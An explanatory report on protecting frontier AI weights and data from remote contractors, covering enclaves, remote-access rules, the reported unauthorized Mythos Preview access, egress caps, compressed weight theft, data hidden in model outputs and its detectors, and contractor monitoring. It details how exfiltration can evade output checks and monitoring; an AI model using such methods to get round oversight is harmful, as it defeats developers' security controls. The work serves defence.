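Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples, can work in much the same way. The contractor uploads examples, the server trains the model on them, and she receives the name of a new model that she can query but not download. Her examples may be harmful, and fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing anything flagged. They admit that current screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The new model should therefore have its own short list of users, even if everyone on the project can use the original model.

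Access for measuring a model's internals is harder to arrange. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic project based at Northeastern University, provides this access for openly published models. A researcher writes a short program specifying the internal values she wants to read or change, and the project's server runs it on the model and returns the results. A developer could offer the same kind of access to a secret model but would have to restrict the programs much more tightly, since a program that can read any internal value may be able to read the weights too.

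Checking each operation separately may not be enough. In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which someone extracts data by combining operations that are each authorised. For example, one permitted command might load a block of weights for a calculation, and another might return the result. If the calculation is multiplication by one, the two commands together return the weights. They suggest joining operations into larger fixed units and verifying that these leak nothing alone or in combination, which would make the software harder to write.

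### The ban on interactive coding

Most AI researchers work in interactive environments, where they type a line of code, look at the result and then decide what to type next. Thiergart and colleagues would ban such environments from weight enclaves and require every program to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there. The reason is most likely that code typed interactively runs before anyone else can review it.

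The ban would be hardest on interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. The draft places this research inside the enclaves because it needs direct access to the weights. But the work is exploratory, and a researcher may try forty small variations in an afternoon. If each variation needed its own review, she would get very little done.

The draft allows rapid prototyping in the wider isolated network, so she could get around this by developing her method there on a less sensitive model and submitting only the finished program. A developer could also approve a measuring tool once and let her vary its settings, such as which layer to read. That would cover many of the forty variations, but not an idea the tool's designers hadn't anticipated. Below SL5, most developers would probably find a complete ban too restrictive, but they could apply it first to contractors and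 to their own most capable models.

### NIST's rule on remote access

NIST's control for connections from outside, AC-17, requires an organisation to set out who may use each type of remote access it allows and how they must connect, and to authorise each type before anyone uses it. NIST also defines several optional or stricter additions to the control, which it calls enhancements.

| Part of AC-17 | What it requires | For a contractor at home |
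|---|---|---|
| (1) | Automatic monitoring and control of remote sessions | The server records the session and can end it |
| (2) | Encryption | Her internet provider cannot read the traffic |
| (3) | Entry only through managed access points | She connects to a gateway, never straight to a cluster |
| (4) | Powerful commands only for listed needs, with a record | She cannot administer a system from home by default |
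| (6) | Protection of information about how remote access works | Addresses and instructions stay out of public documents |
| (9) | Ability to cut off access within a set time | An administrator can disconnect her in, say, ten minutes |

NIST includes the first four in its standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems and lets each organisation decide whether to use the last two. Like the rule on home working, AC-17 has blanks for the organisation to fill in. A developer could satisfy the basic requirement by authorising any laptop to connect through a virtual private network (VPN) and writing that down.

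A VPN would be a poor choice for most contractors because it joins the laptop to the developer's network, where malware on the laptop can look for other machines. The Frontier Model Forum also advises its members not to rely on network location alone, and to check the user and the device as well. The SL5 draft's own additions on access control do not mention AC-17, the control on remote access. It would add little, because the draft requires every point of access to be inside a secure facility.

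### What a remote desktop sends

A remote desktop lets a contractor use a computer in the developer's data centre without connecting her own computer to the network there. The programs and files stay in the data centre, where the programs run. Her own computer sends keystrokes and mouse movements and receives a picture of the screen and, usually, sound.

A high-definition screen has about two million pixels, so one uncompressed image takes up around 6 megabytes, and sending thirty a second would require 1.5 gigabits per second. Remote desktop software avoids this by compressing the image and sending only the parts that have changed. Someone who is reading or typing may need less than one megabit per second, so the system works on an ordinary home connection.

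Most products can carry a lot more than the picture, and an administrator who wants to protect files has to turn the extras off.

- The shared clipboard lets a contractor copy text, and in many products whole files, on one computer and paste them on the other.
- Drive sharing makes the home computer's disk appear inside the remote desktop, so she can drag a file across.
- Printing sends a document to her home printer, or to a program that saves it as a file.
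- USB sharing connects a memory stick at home to the remote machine.

The server has to enforce these settings, because a contractor controls the software on her own computer and can switch anything back on there. Defaults also matter, since busy administrators tend to leave them alone. Microsoft announced in 2025 that new machines in its Windows 365 service would start with all four turned off. Some products let users paste text into the remote desktop but not copy it out, which suits an annotator who needs to bring in a citation from a law database. Blocking the clipboard achieves little if the remote desktop has a browser with open internet access, since a contractor can email files to herself.

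When features such as clipboard sharing and file transfer are turned off, a remote desktop gives files much of the protection that an office did. No tasks are stored on the contractor's laptop, so a thief can't get them from it and nothing has to be deleted when the contract ends. Someone with a camera can still photograph the text on the screen.

### Malware on the home computer

Malware on the contractor's home computer can capture whatever is on the screen, for example by taking a screenshot every second. It can also record what the contractor types, including her password.

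Once a contractor has logged in, even with a hardware key, malware on her computer can type into the remote desktop. The remote machine can't distinguish these keystrokes from her own. While she is away from her computer, the malware could open the other tasks in her queue and take a screenshot of each one. It could even type a short program into a text editor and run it, which would get around a ban on file transfer. This is slow but workable, since typing a 3,000-character program at 100 characters a second takes half a minute.

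The harm an intruder can do from a contractor's compromised home computer depends on what the remote desktop allows. An annotator's desktop can be limited to a single page of tasks, but an engineer's needs an editor and the ability to run programs. Some products try to block screenshots and keystroke recording on the home computer, which probably stops common malware, but an intruder with full control of the computer can usually get around these features. A laptop that the developer manages is better for engineers. Requiring a touch of the hardware key before each dangerous command also helps, though malware could time its request to coincide with one that the engineer expects.

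The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses the term "browse-up" for administering a system from a device that is less trustworthy than the system. It advises against the practice. Adding an intermediate machine doesn't remove the risk, because whoever controls the first device controls the session.

### How American defence rules treat the home computer

The US Defense Department is less strict in its rules for suppliers, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began adding to contracts in November 2025. Level 2 has 110 security requirements and covers companies that handle controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret.

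A company first has to work out which of its machines the requirements cover. The rule excludes a computer that only displays a remote desktop, if its settings prevent it from processing, storing or transmitting the protected information beyond keyboard, video and mouse signals. The remote desktop and the servers behind it remain covered. The duty to protect the information at alternate work sites also still applies, so an employee can't leave a protected drawing on the screen in a café.

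This exemption saves small suppliers a lot of money. A firm with 40 employees working from home can secure one set of virtual machines and let the employees use whatever computers they have. The exemption also gives companies a strong reason to turn off the clipboard and file transfer, because a computer that can receive files loses the exemption.

The exemption assumes that seeing information is much less serious than holding a file of it. That is mostly right for model weights, but it works badly for grading instructions or test questions, because an infected computer that only displays them can copy them all in an evening. CMMC applies to AI developers only if they do defence work of this kind, but a vendor may use the same argument to tell clients that annotators' computers are "out of scope". That term describes what an assessment covers, and the client should still ask what happens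 if one of those computers has malware.

### The access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a group of outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a closely restricted Anthropic model, without breaking into Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic had announced the model on April 7 and withheld it from general release because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions around 40 other organisations with access.

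Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the story on April 21. It relies on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documentation its reporters saw. According to The Next Web, the documentation included screenshots and a live demonstration, so someone outside the permitted group very likely had access. The account of how they got it relies much more on the unnamed person.

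In that person's account, a handful of people in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, looked for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that searched public websites. One of them had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company they had done contract work for. The longest public extract, in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, says the group then made "an educated guess about the model's online location". They knew the format Anthropic had used for other models, and the person said the Mercor breach had revealed such details. They gained access on the day of the announcement.

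The group had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its report. The person said they wanted to play with new models, not do damage, and that they stuck to tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. They also claimed to have access to many other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic has confirmed much less. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments". In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said it had so far found no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. Its statement did not mention a contractor, a guessed location or Mercor. The statement is compatible with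 Bloomberg's account, including the claim about other models if the vendor's environment could also reach them.

Other outlets disagree about the role of the contractor's employee. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group entered with the credentials of a member who worked for the contractor, which suggests that the member was willing. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker opened the model to "colleagues". But PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, a page by a security company, describes the credentials as "compromised", which suggests theft. Nothing in the published extracts from Bloomberg supports theft, and it seems considerably more likely that the worker took part willingly. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so the question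 remains unsettled.

### Which controls would have stopped it

If Bloomberg's account is right, the most important missing control was a permission check for each model. The contractor's account was valid for some Anthropic models, and apparently nothing blocked it from reaching another. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* quotes Shane Fry, the technology chief of an outside security company, who said that the users reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Fry was repeating reports and had no stated inside knowledge, but his description is consistent with Bloomberg's account. A server that limited each account to a list of permitted models would have stopped the group even if they had guessed the model's exact location.

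Keeping the location secret would have been a much weaker defence, because dozens of organisations needed to know it and, after the Mercor breach, Anthropic had reason to assume that outsiders knew its naming habits. Under AC-17(6), organisations should still protect this kind of information, and a random address would have been harder to guess than one that followed a pattern.

An expiry date might have closed the account earlier if the contract work had finished, since the account should have closed at that point. It would have made no difference if the work was still going on. It is unclear which was the case, because Slashdot's extract refers to contract work the person had performed, while The Next Web describes someone currently employed at a contractor.

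A hardware key would have helped against stolen credentials, but it does far less against a contractor who willingly lets friends use the session. Least privilege still helps, because the friends can do only what the contractor's access allows.

The vendor's environment is the hardest part to judge. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites people familiar with the matter who linked the claimed access to an external development platform, not to the service Anthropic's ordinary customers use. Some platforms of this kind use a single key for the whole vendor, so every request reaches the developer under the vendor's name, and the developer cannot tell which contractor sent it. The developer must therefore rely on the vendor to block unauthorized people. It would be safer if each request carried proof of who made it, so that the developer's server could check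 that person's access rights.

David Lindner, a security chief at another company, blamed the number of people with access. He told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model and that a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). He may be right about leaks in general, but a shorter list of launch partners would not have kept this group out, because the person in Bloomberg's account came in through a company that evaluated models for Anthropic.

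### The rights three contractors need

The table shows how these controls apply to three contractors who work from home: a lawyer who grades answers about leases, the engineer with the slow data loader, and an interpretability researcher who studies whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

| | Lawyer | Engineer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | The tasks in her queue and their instructions | The loader's source code and a small sample of data | The model's answers and summaries of its internal values |
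| Can change | Her own grades, until she submits them | A draft of the code | The settings of approved measuring programs |
| Contact with weights | None, beyond the answers she grades | None directly, but his code may run beside them | Only through a narrow interface |
| Works through | A web page or a locked-down remote desktop | A remote desktop on a managed laptop | The same, with a queue for her programs |
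| Needs a second person for | Nothing in her normal work | Every change that goes into use | New measuring programs and any raw output |
| Access ends | Task by task, and after 30 idle days | After six weeks | When the study ends |

An intruder with the lawyer's account gets perhaps twenty tasks and one set of instructions. The instructions are the more serious loss, because every lawyer on the project uses the same ones and access rules cannot withhold them from people who need them for the work.

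The engineer's account may well be the most dangerous, even though the researcher works closest to the weights. The engineer never sees the weights, but if he hides a few lines in the data loader and the loader later runs on a machine that holds weights, those lines may be able to read them. The second person who reviews his changes therefore protects the weights as well as the data. That reviewer should be an employee who understands the code, and the engineer should not be able to change the code after the review.

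The size of a researcher's results affects whether she can safely download them. Suppose the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte internal values for every word it reads. That comes to 2 megabytes per word. A study of 1,000 test questions with 500 words each would produce one terabyte, as much data as the weights of a large model. An interface that let her download all of it would also have enough capacity for someone to steal the model. If the server instead averages the values over all the words in the questions before sending them, she receives 2 megabytes, which is enough to compare how the model responds to tests and to ordinary requests. She can no longer examine individual words, but she can ask a second person to approve the release of the raw values for a few of them.

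## Limits on what can leave

An interface that returns averages instead of raw values limits what one researcher can download. A developer can also limit everything that leaves the systems holding the weights, by capping how many bits may go out each second. The cap is applied in the data centre, so it works the same way wherever the person requesting data is. How well it protects an asset depends almost entirely on the asset's size.

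### How long a theft takes

The time needed to move an asset out through capped connections is

T = S / (c × k × B)

where S is the size of the asset in bits, c is the factor by which a thief can compress it, k is the number of routes or accounts the thief uses, and B is the rate allowed on each. The table uses a rate of 100 kilobits per second.

| Asset | Compression (c) | Routes (k) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
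| 1 terabyte of weights | None | 1 | 926 days |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 4 times | 10 | 23 days |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 16 times | 10 | 6 days |
| 1 megabyte of test questions | None | 1 | 80 seconds |

Ten accounts help the thief only if each has its own allowance. If the cap applies to the total flow out of the enclave, k is always 1, and the 23 days in the second row become 231. The cap also has to cover the combined flow from every place that holds the same weights. If three data centres have separate caps, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a third of the file from each.

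A cap on data transfer low enough to protect short texts would make the connection unusable. A developer would have to limit the connection to a quarter of a bit per second, or one letter every 32 seconds, for one megabyte of questions (over 300 pages) to take a year to copy out.

A cap also does little against distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train an imitation. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the original report, Anthropic considers an attempt successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in the imitation's coding, hacking or biology. If a transcript averages 20 kilobytes, 10,000 of them would pass through the cap in the table in under four and a half hours. Anthropic tries to make the transcripts less useful by summarising the model's reasoning and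 having a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that Fable 5 writes between actions. In Anthropic's tests, this clearly reduced what an imitator gained in coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology, but the company calls the defences "not yet highly robust".

A cap also does not stop someone from using a model where it is. The August report also describes an incident that is very probably the April access to Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key, which gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This fits poorly with Bloomberg's account of a guessed location, though both could be partly right. Anthropic found that no weights had left, and ordinary prompts and answers would have been far below any plausible cap.

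### The hardware cap in the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard requires a physical limit on the data leaving each weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit so that it holds even if nobody notices a theft. An intruder who controls a server can usually change its settings, but a separate device on the cable is much harder to reach. Traffic monitoring continues alongside the limit.

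The draft gives no figure for the cap and tells each developer to choose one based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects. Suppose a developer wants the theft of one terabyte to take at least a year, and assumes that a thief can compress the weights 16 times. The cap then has to be about 16 kilobits per second, or about 330 words of plain text a second. A person reads about four words a second, so the connection could serve some 80 people reading without a break. This is enough for a research team but far too little for a public chatbot. The draft is mainly about models that a developer uses internally to automate its own research, where such a low limit is more realistic.

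The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it, and the draft requires other controls where it isn't. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. A developer can move systems that exchange a lot of data into the enclave, remove the model's reasoning before sending an answer, or send only totals. The model could also plan an experiment for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

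Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. One terabyte a day by courier equals 93 megabits per second, over 900 times the rate in the table, so the courier route needs its own guards and approvals. Couriers may also be too slow for training that spreads one model across several data centres, because the machines normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange of drives a day. They list as an open question whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to replace the drives.

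NIST's underlying control, SC-7(10), also requires an organisation to test, at intervals it chooses, whether data can get out. For contractors, a useful test would start from one of their accounts, with its actual permissions.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth when it activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. Unlike the SL5 proposal, these limits rely partly on detection. When unusual bandwidth use suggests possible theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to take the weights without detection, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. To set the limits, the company also had to find out which data was leaving its internal systems and why, and it said this had improved its ability to detect and respond to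 attacks.

The limits were still in place in August 2026, when the risk report listed them among ten controls on weights. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits have exceptions. ASL-3 still did not cover sophisticated insiders, and the report also put states using chains of unknown software flaws outside its scope.

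Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on October 19, 2026, commits to protections at least as rigorous as the current ones but doesn't mention egress limits. Anthropic has never published an egress rate, so outsiders can't use the formula to calculate whether a theft would take hours or years.

### How far weights can shrink

Compression weakens any cap on outgoing data, and thieves can compress a model more than ordinary users. A company that compresses a model to run it cheaply needs the small version to work immediately, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested this on two small open models. They compressed each model, retrained it briefly, and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

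| Model | Size after compression | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1/14 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1/28 | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1/5 | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1/7 | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1/11 | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The headline claim of 16 to 100 times compression with minimal losses goes further than these results. The lower end is based on the smaller model. The larger one lost 22 points at about 11 times compression, although it received only a twentieth as much retraining, so the comparison is not quite fair. The upper end is based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and Brown and colleagues did not run full tests on that model. Still, a developer that sets its cap by assuming fourfold compression is probably too optimistic. Sixteenfold seems a sensible planning figure until somebody tests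 a large model properly.

Their paper uses essentially the same formula as above to estimate how long a theft through a public chatbot would take. It assumes a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes, and a thief with 200,000 accounts. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of that text can carry hidden data. On these assumptions the theft takes about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days if the thief compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size. If the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent. If the daily chance of noticing is 1 percent, the thief's chance of finishing the compressed theft falls to 15 percent. If each account also received one image a day, the compressed theft would take less than four days.

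Stealing the compressed weights through contractors' accounts would take about a century, assuming 1,000 annotator accounts instead of 200,000, and text only. A developer that lets annotators work with images or video would need to redo this calculation.

Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress, but compression became only 3 to 10 percent harder. A second defence rearranged the weights at intervals so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. The researchers themselves found a way to undo much of the rearrangement.

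### Data hidden in a model's answers

Since the model's answers have to leave the enclave, someone who controls the server could hide stolen data in them by slightly altering the model's choice of words. An accomplice with an ordinary account would then collect and decode the answers. The person who tampers with the server could be a contract engineer whose code runs on it, and the accomplice could be an annotator.

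A developer can check whether someone is hiding stolen weights in a model's output by running the model again. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of one) partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted computer with the same prompt, weights and seed should choose the same tokens, so a different token suggests that something interfered with the first machine. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested such a check on open models of up to 30 billion parameters. On one of the largest, it limited a thief to less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing information, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, a one-terabyte model that could have leaked in about a day would take over 200 days. That figure appears to assume uncompressed weights.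 If the thief can compress them to a sixteenth of their size, 200 days become less than two weeks.

False alarms are the main difficulty, because chips round numbers slightly differently and a rerun sometimes picks a different token when two were almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-alarm rate as under 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. Even at the lower rate, if it applies to each token, a 500-token answer would have about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and 250 such answers would produce about a dozen.

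*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up, confirms that this problem is serious. On four open models, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. When set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, the 2025 detector flagged nearly every honest series of 250 answers and completely missed the simpler of two simulated attacks. This test may be a little harsh, since the 2025 paper did not specify how to combine alarms over time.

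The new detector judges whole answers and adds up weak evidence across them. It gives more weight to a mismatch where the two best tokens had very different scores, because rounding is less likely to explain it. The design keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts, as long as the prompts and software stay similar to those used to set it up. In the tests, it raised no false alarms and caught the simpler attack every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

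The stronger attacker knew the seed and could therefore make changes that looked like rounding errors. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues always caught this attacker on one model at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but never on another, even at 0.03. At that rate, a 500-token answer carries about 15 bits. Stealing one terabyte of weights, compressed 16 times, would take some 33 billion answers, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about 17. Like a bandwidth cap, output checking can therefore make stealing weights impractically slow, but it leaves passwords and keys exposed. A developer should keep keys off the machines that produce answers as far as possible, and protect the seeds as carefully as the keys.

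Anthropic has put some of this into use. By October 2026 it was running a prototype on production traffic to check whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all internal token traffic so that later tampering would be detectable, and this had caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. The company has not published the prototype's false-alarm rate or the share of traffic it covers.

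### What a cap costs

A low cap gets in the way of ordinary engineering. When a program crashes, engineers often want a copy of the machine's memory to find out why. At 100 kilobits per second, it would take 74 days to send out a copy of the memory of one AI chip with 80 gigabytes. The copy might also contain weights, which the cap is meant to keep inside. The engineers would instead have to find the fault with tools that run inside the enclave and send out a short report.

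Remote desktops send images, so even a contractor who is only reading may use several hundred kilobits per second. One session on a machine inside the enclave could therefore exceed the cap by itself. Raising the cap to one megabit per second would let a thief take a terabyte, compressed 16-fold, in six days. It is much better to run the contractor's desktop outside the enclave and let only text cross the boundary.

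Developers can also compress the legitimate answers, which leaves less traffic in which a thief could hide stolen data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers briefly, then compressed the result to about 3 percent of the original size. At that ratio, a developer with a cap of 16 kilobits per second could send about 22 answers per second, each originally 500 words long, instead of two every three seconds. But an evaluator who needs a model's exact words can't use a rewritten version, and compression that preserves every word saves less.

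The same paper describes a more extreme method, in which a weak model outside the boundary asks a strong model inside it ten yes-or-no questions and then uses the replies to improve its own answer, so only ten bits need to leave. Depending on the test, the weak model corrected between 7 and 72 percent of the answers that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. However, Rinberg and colleagues also let the weak model answer its own questions, and it often did about as well. On one set of school mathematics problems it corrected 19 percent alone and 23 percent with help, and on a set of competition problems it did better alone. The method is therefore not yet a substitute for access to the strong model.

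Nobody has published a good estimate of how much less work a frontier developer would get done under strict isolation. Anthropic spent much of 2026 building prototype environments to measure this but has not released the measurements. It says it plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

### Filters for text

A contractor can record anything she can see on a screen. The remaining controls for text can therefore catch mistakes and careless thieves, or help a developer discover a leak afterwards, but they can't stop a contractor who is determined to copy what she reads.

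A data-loss filter inspects outgoing emails, uploads and web forms and blocks those that seem to contain protected material. The simplest filters search for patterns, such as a project's code name or the format of a password. Others compare the text with stored fingerprints of confidential documents, so they can detect a paragraph from a grading manual even if the manual's title is missing. A contractor who pastes a test question into a public chatbot by mistake would probably trigger this kind of filter.

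Filters are easy to evade deliberately. Rinberg and colleagues, in their work on checking model outputs, point out that a thief can defeat pattern rules by writing the same information in another form. They also describe filters that flag text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but a careful thief can make the text read naturally. A thief who wants grading instructions doesn't need a code, because a paraphrase in ordinary English carries the same information.

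False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. If 1,000 annotators each send 50 messages a day and the filter wrongly stops 0.5 percent of them, somebody has to review 250 harmless messages every day. Filters work well on a managed laptop or a remote desktop, but on a contractor's own computer they cover only what passes through the vendor's systems, not a chatbot she opens in another window.

### Checking results by hand

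National statistical offices let outside researchers study confidential records on people and companies, often from the researcher's own university or home. The researcher works on a remote desktop and cannot download anything. She submits each result, such as a table of incomes by town, to trained staff, who check that nobody could identify a person from it before they send it to her. A common rule of thumb is that every number must be based on data from at least ten people. Britain's Office for National Statistics runs such a service, and British law makes it a crime for a researcher to disclose information about identifiable people.

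This would suit some AI contractors well. An interpretability researcher who wants average internal values, or an evaluator who needs a table of scores, takes away something much smaller than the protected asset, and a checker can see what it is. The checker would need rules adapted to the purpose, such as a maximum file size, a minimum number of test questions behind each average, and a ban on raw text. The checker should also see what the same person took away earlier, because tables that are harmless on their own can leak data when combined, just as permitted commands can.

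The method helps much less with annotation. A statistician can calculate an average without looking at individual records, but an annotator has to read the records, including any secrets in them, before there is any output to check.

The main drawback of checking results before release is the time it takes. If 30 researchers each submit two results a day and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take ten hours a day, which is more than one person's working day. Researchers who have to wait until the next morning for results will also ask for more at once, which makes each check harder. A developer can have a program automatically release results of a few approved types and have people check the rest.

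### Marks that trace a leak

Besides displaying the reader's name on each page, a developer can hide a mark in the text to help trace a leak. Suppose a manual has ten places where either of two wordings would do, such as "start" or "begin". These choices give 1,024 versions, enough for each of 1,000 annotators to receive a different one. If the manual appears online, the wording identifies whose copy it was.

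In practice, ten places are too few. Someone who leaks one paragraph may reveal only two of the choices, which would leave about 250 suspects. Two annotators can find the differences by comparing their copies, and a chatbot can remove them by paraphrasing the whole manual in seconds. Different wordings may also lead annotators to grade differently, which would damage the data, so the variations have to be trivial.

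Even a successful trace may not lead to a remedy. In 2019 the lyrics website Genius said it had hidden a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its texts and found it in Google's search results. Google said it licensed its lyrics from other companies. American courts dismissed Genius's claims because they fell under copyright law and Genius did not own the lyrics. A developer that wants to act on a trace should have a contract that clearly forbids the disclosure.

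Weights can carry marks as well. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit label in one layer of a small model, enough to record when and where a copy was made. Embedding the label took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens. They consider this the most attractive of their defences because it requires so few resources. They did not test it against someone trying to remove the label, and a developer can read the label only after obtaining the stolen weights. Labels would be most useful when a developer gives copies to several outside evaluators and one of the copies is later published.

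### Decoys

A decoy is an item with no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. For example, a false password or cloud key can open nothing but send an alert when somebody tries it. The group behind the LiteLLM attack reportedly tested stolen keys automatically, so a decoy key on an affected machine might have warned its owner within hours. A false document called "master grading manual" in a vendor's shared folder works similarly, although curious employees will open it too.

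Decoys can also show where a text has gone. In 2011 Google accused Microsoft's search engine Bing of copying its results. Google had invented results for about 100 nonsense search terms, and Bing later displayed a few of those results. Microsoft replied that it had used browsing data from customers who had agreed to share it. The decoys showed that information from Google had reached Bing, but not that anyone had deliberately copied it.

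A developer could plant invented facts among its training tasks in the same way, such as a question about a court case that never happened. If a competitor's model later gives the invented answer, the tasks have probably leaked. The developer has to remove the decoys before training its own model, and must not score annotators on them, since an honest lawyer doing the task will report that the case doesn't exist. Giving each vendor different decoys would also show where the leak came from.

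## Monitoring contractors at a distance

A decoy helps only if somebody reads the alert and works out what happened. Other monitoring also depends on people reviewing it. Companies use "monitoring" to mean three different things: logs on the protected system, programs that record what happens on the contractor's device, and cameras that show the room. A dishonest contractor can interfere with some of these much more easily than others.

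### Logs on the protected system

When a contractor opens a task, the server can record the account, task, time, device and internet address. For an engineer, it can also record each command and the amount of data transferred out. Contractors don't control the server, so they can't delete these entries, and the entries are as complete for a remote contractor as for someone in the developer's office.

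An administrator may still be able to alter the logs, so a developer can copy each entry immediately to a second machine that the platform's administrators cannot change. If the tasks are on a vendor's platform, the developer should ask for its own copy of the logs, since an intruder who controls the platform would want to erase them.

Logs record what an account did, but not who was typing or whether anyone photographed the screen. They make it much easier to detect someone who steals everything in one night than someone who steals a little every day.

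### Programs on the contractor's device

A monitoring program can take screenshots, list the websites and programs in use, and count or record keystrokes. It can reveal activity that the server doesn't record, such as a chatbot open beside the task.

Screenshots are more likely to catch something a contractor does repeatedly than something she does once. Suppose monitoring software takes one screenshot at a random moment in each ten-minute period, and a contractor opens a chatbot for 20 seconds to paste in a test question. There is about a 3 percent chance that a screenshot shows it. If she does this thirty times, the chance of catching her at least once is about 64 percent.

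A contractor using her own computer can defeat a monitoring program by running it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a window, so that it records only what happens in that window. She can also do the forbidden work on a second computer. Activity counters are even easier to fool, since a cheap gadget can keep the mouse moving. Companies catch some of this, and in 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity. Device monitoring keeps most of its value on a managed laptop, where the contractor can't easily change the software, but is weak on a computer she owns.

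### Cameras in the room

A camera check at login takes a few seconds. Room monitoring runs through the whole shift and may show a second person at the desk or a phone pointed at the screen.

The contractor controls where the webcam points. A typical webcam covers no more than about 40 degrees on either side of centre, so a phone held at 50 degrees is out of view but can still photograph readable text on the screen. The contractor could also attach a recorder to the monitor cable, which no webcam would show, or feed the monitoring software an old video of herself working.

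Software that looks for cheating through a webcam did badly in at least one careful test. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans and colleagues (2021) had 30 students at a Dutch university take an exam monitored by the software, after asking six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. The study was small and covered only one product, but it suggests that cameras work mainly by making people afraid of being caught, and so are a poor substitute for an office's ban on phones.

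### From an alert to a decision

Suppose a lawyer reviews other annotators' answers and can open all 2,000 tasks in her project. She usually opens about 40 a day. At 2:10 one morning, her account starts opening a new task every nine seconds without reviewing any.

The server logs each task, and a rule compares the contractor's rate with her usual one. After 60 tasks, or nine minutes, the rule pauses her account and alerts an analyst. Without the pause, someone using the account could have opened the whole project by 7:10 a.m., before most staff arrived. The pause is easy to reverse, so a false alert does little harm.

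The analyst first looks for innocent explanations. He checks whether other accounts show the same pattern, which would suggest a software fault, and whether the contractor is using her usual laptop and key. Then he calls the number she gave when she was hired, because an intruder might answer a message sent through the account. If she says her manager asked her to find duplicate tasks before a deadline, and the manager confirms it, the analyst restores her access and records a false alarm. If she was asleep, someone else probably has her session, and he ends it and cancels her key.

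If the contractor was working but has no convincing explanation, the developer's security and legal staff have to hear her side and then decide with the vendor whether to end her contract. The analyst should not make that decision alone. In the meantime, the developer treats the 60 tasks as exposed.

### Why most alarms are false

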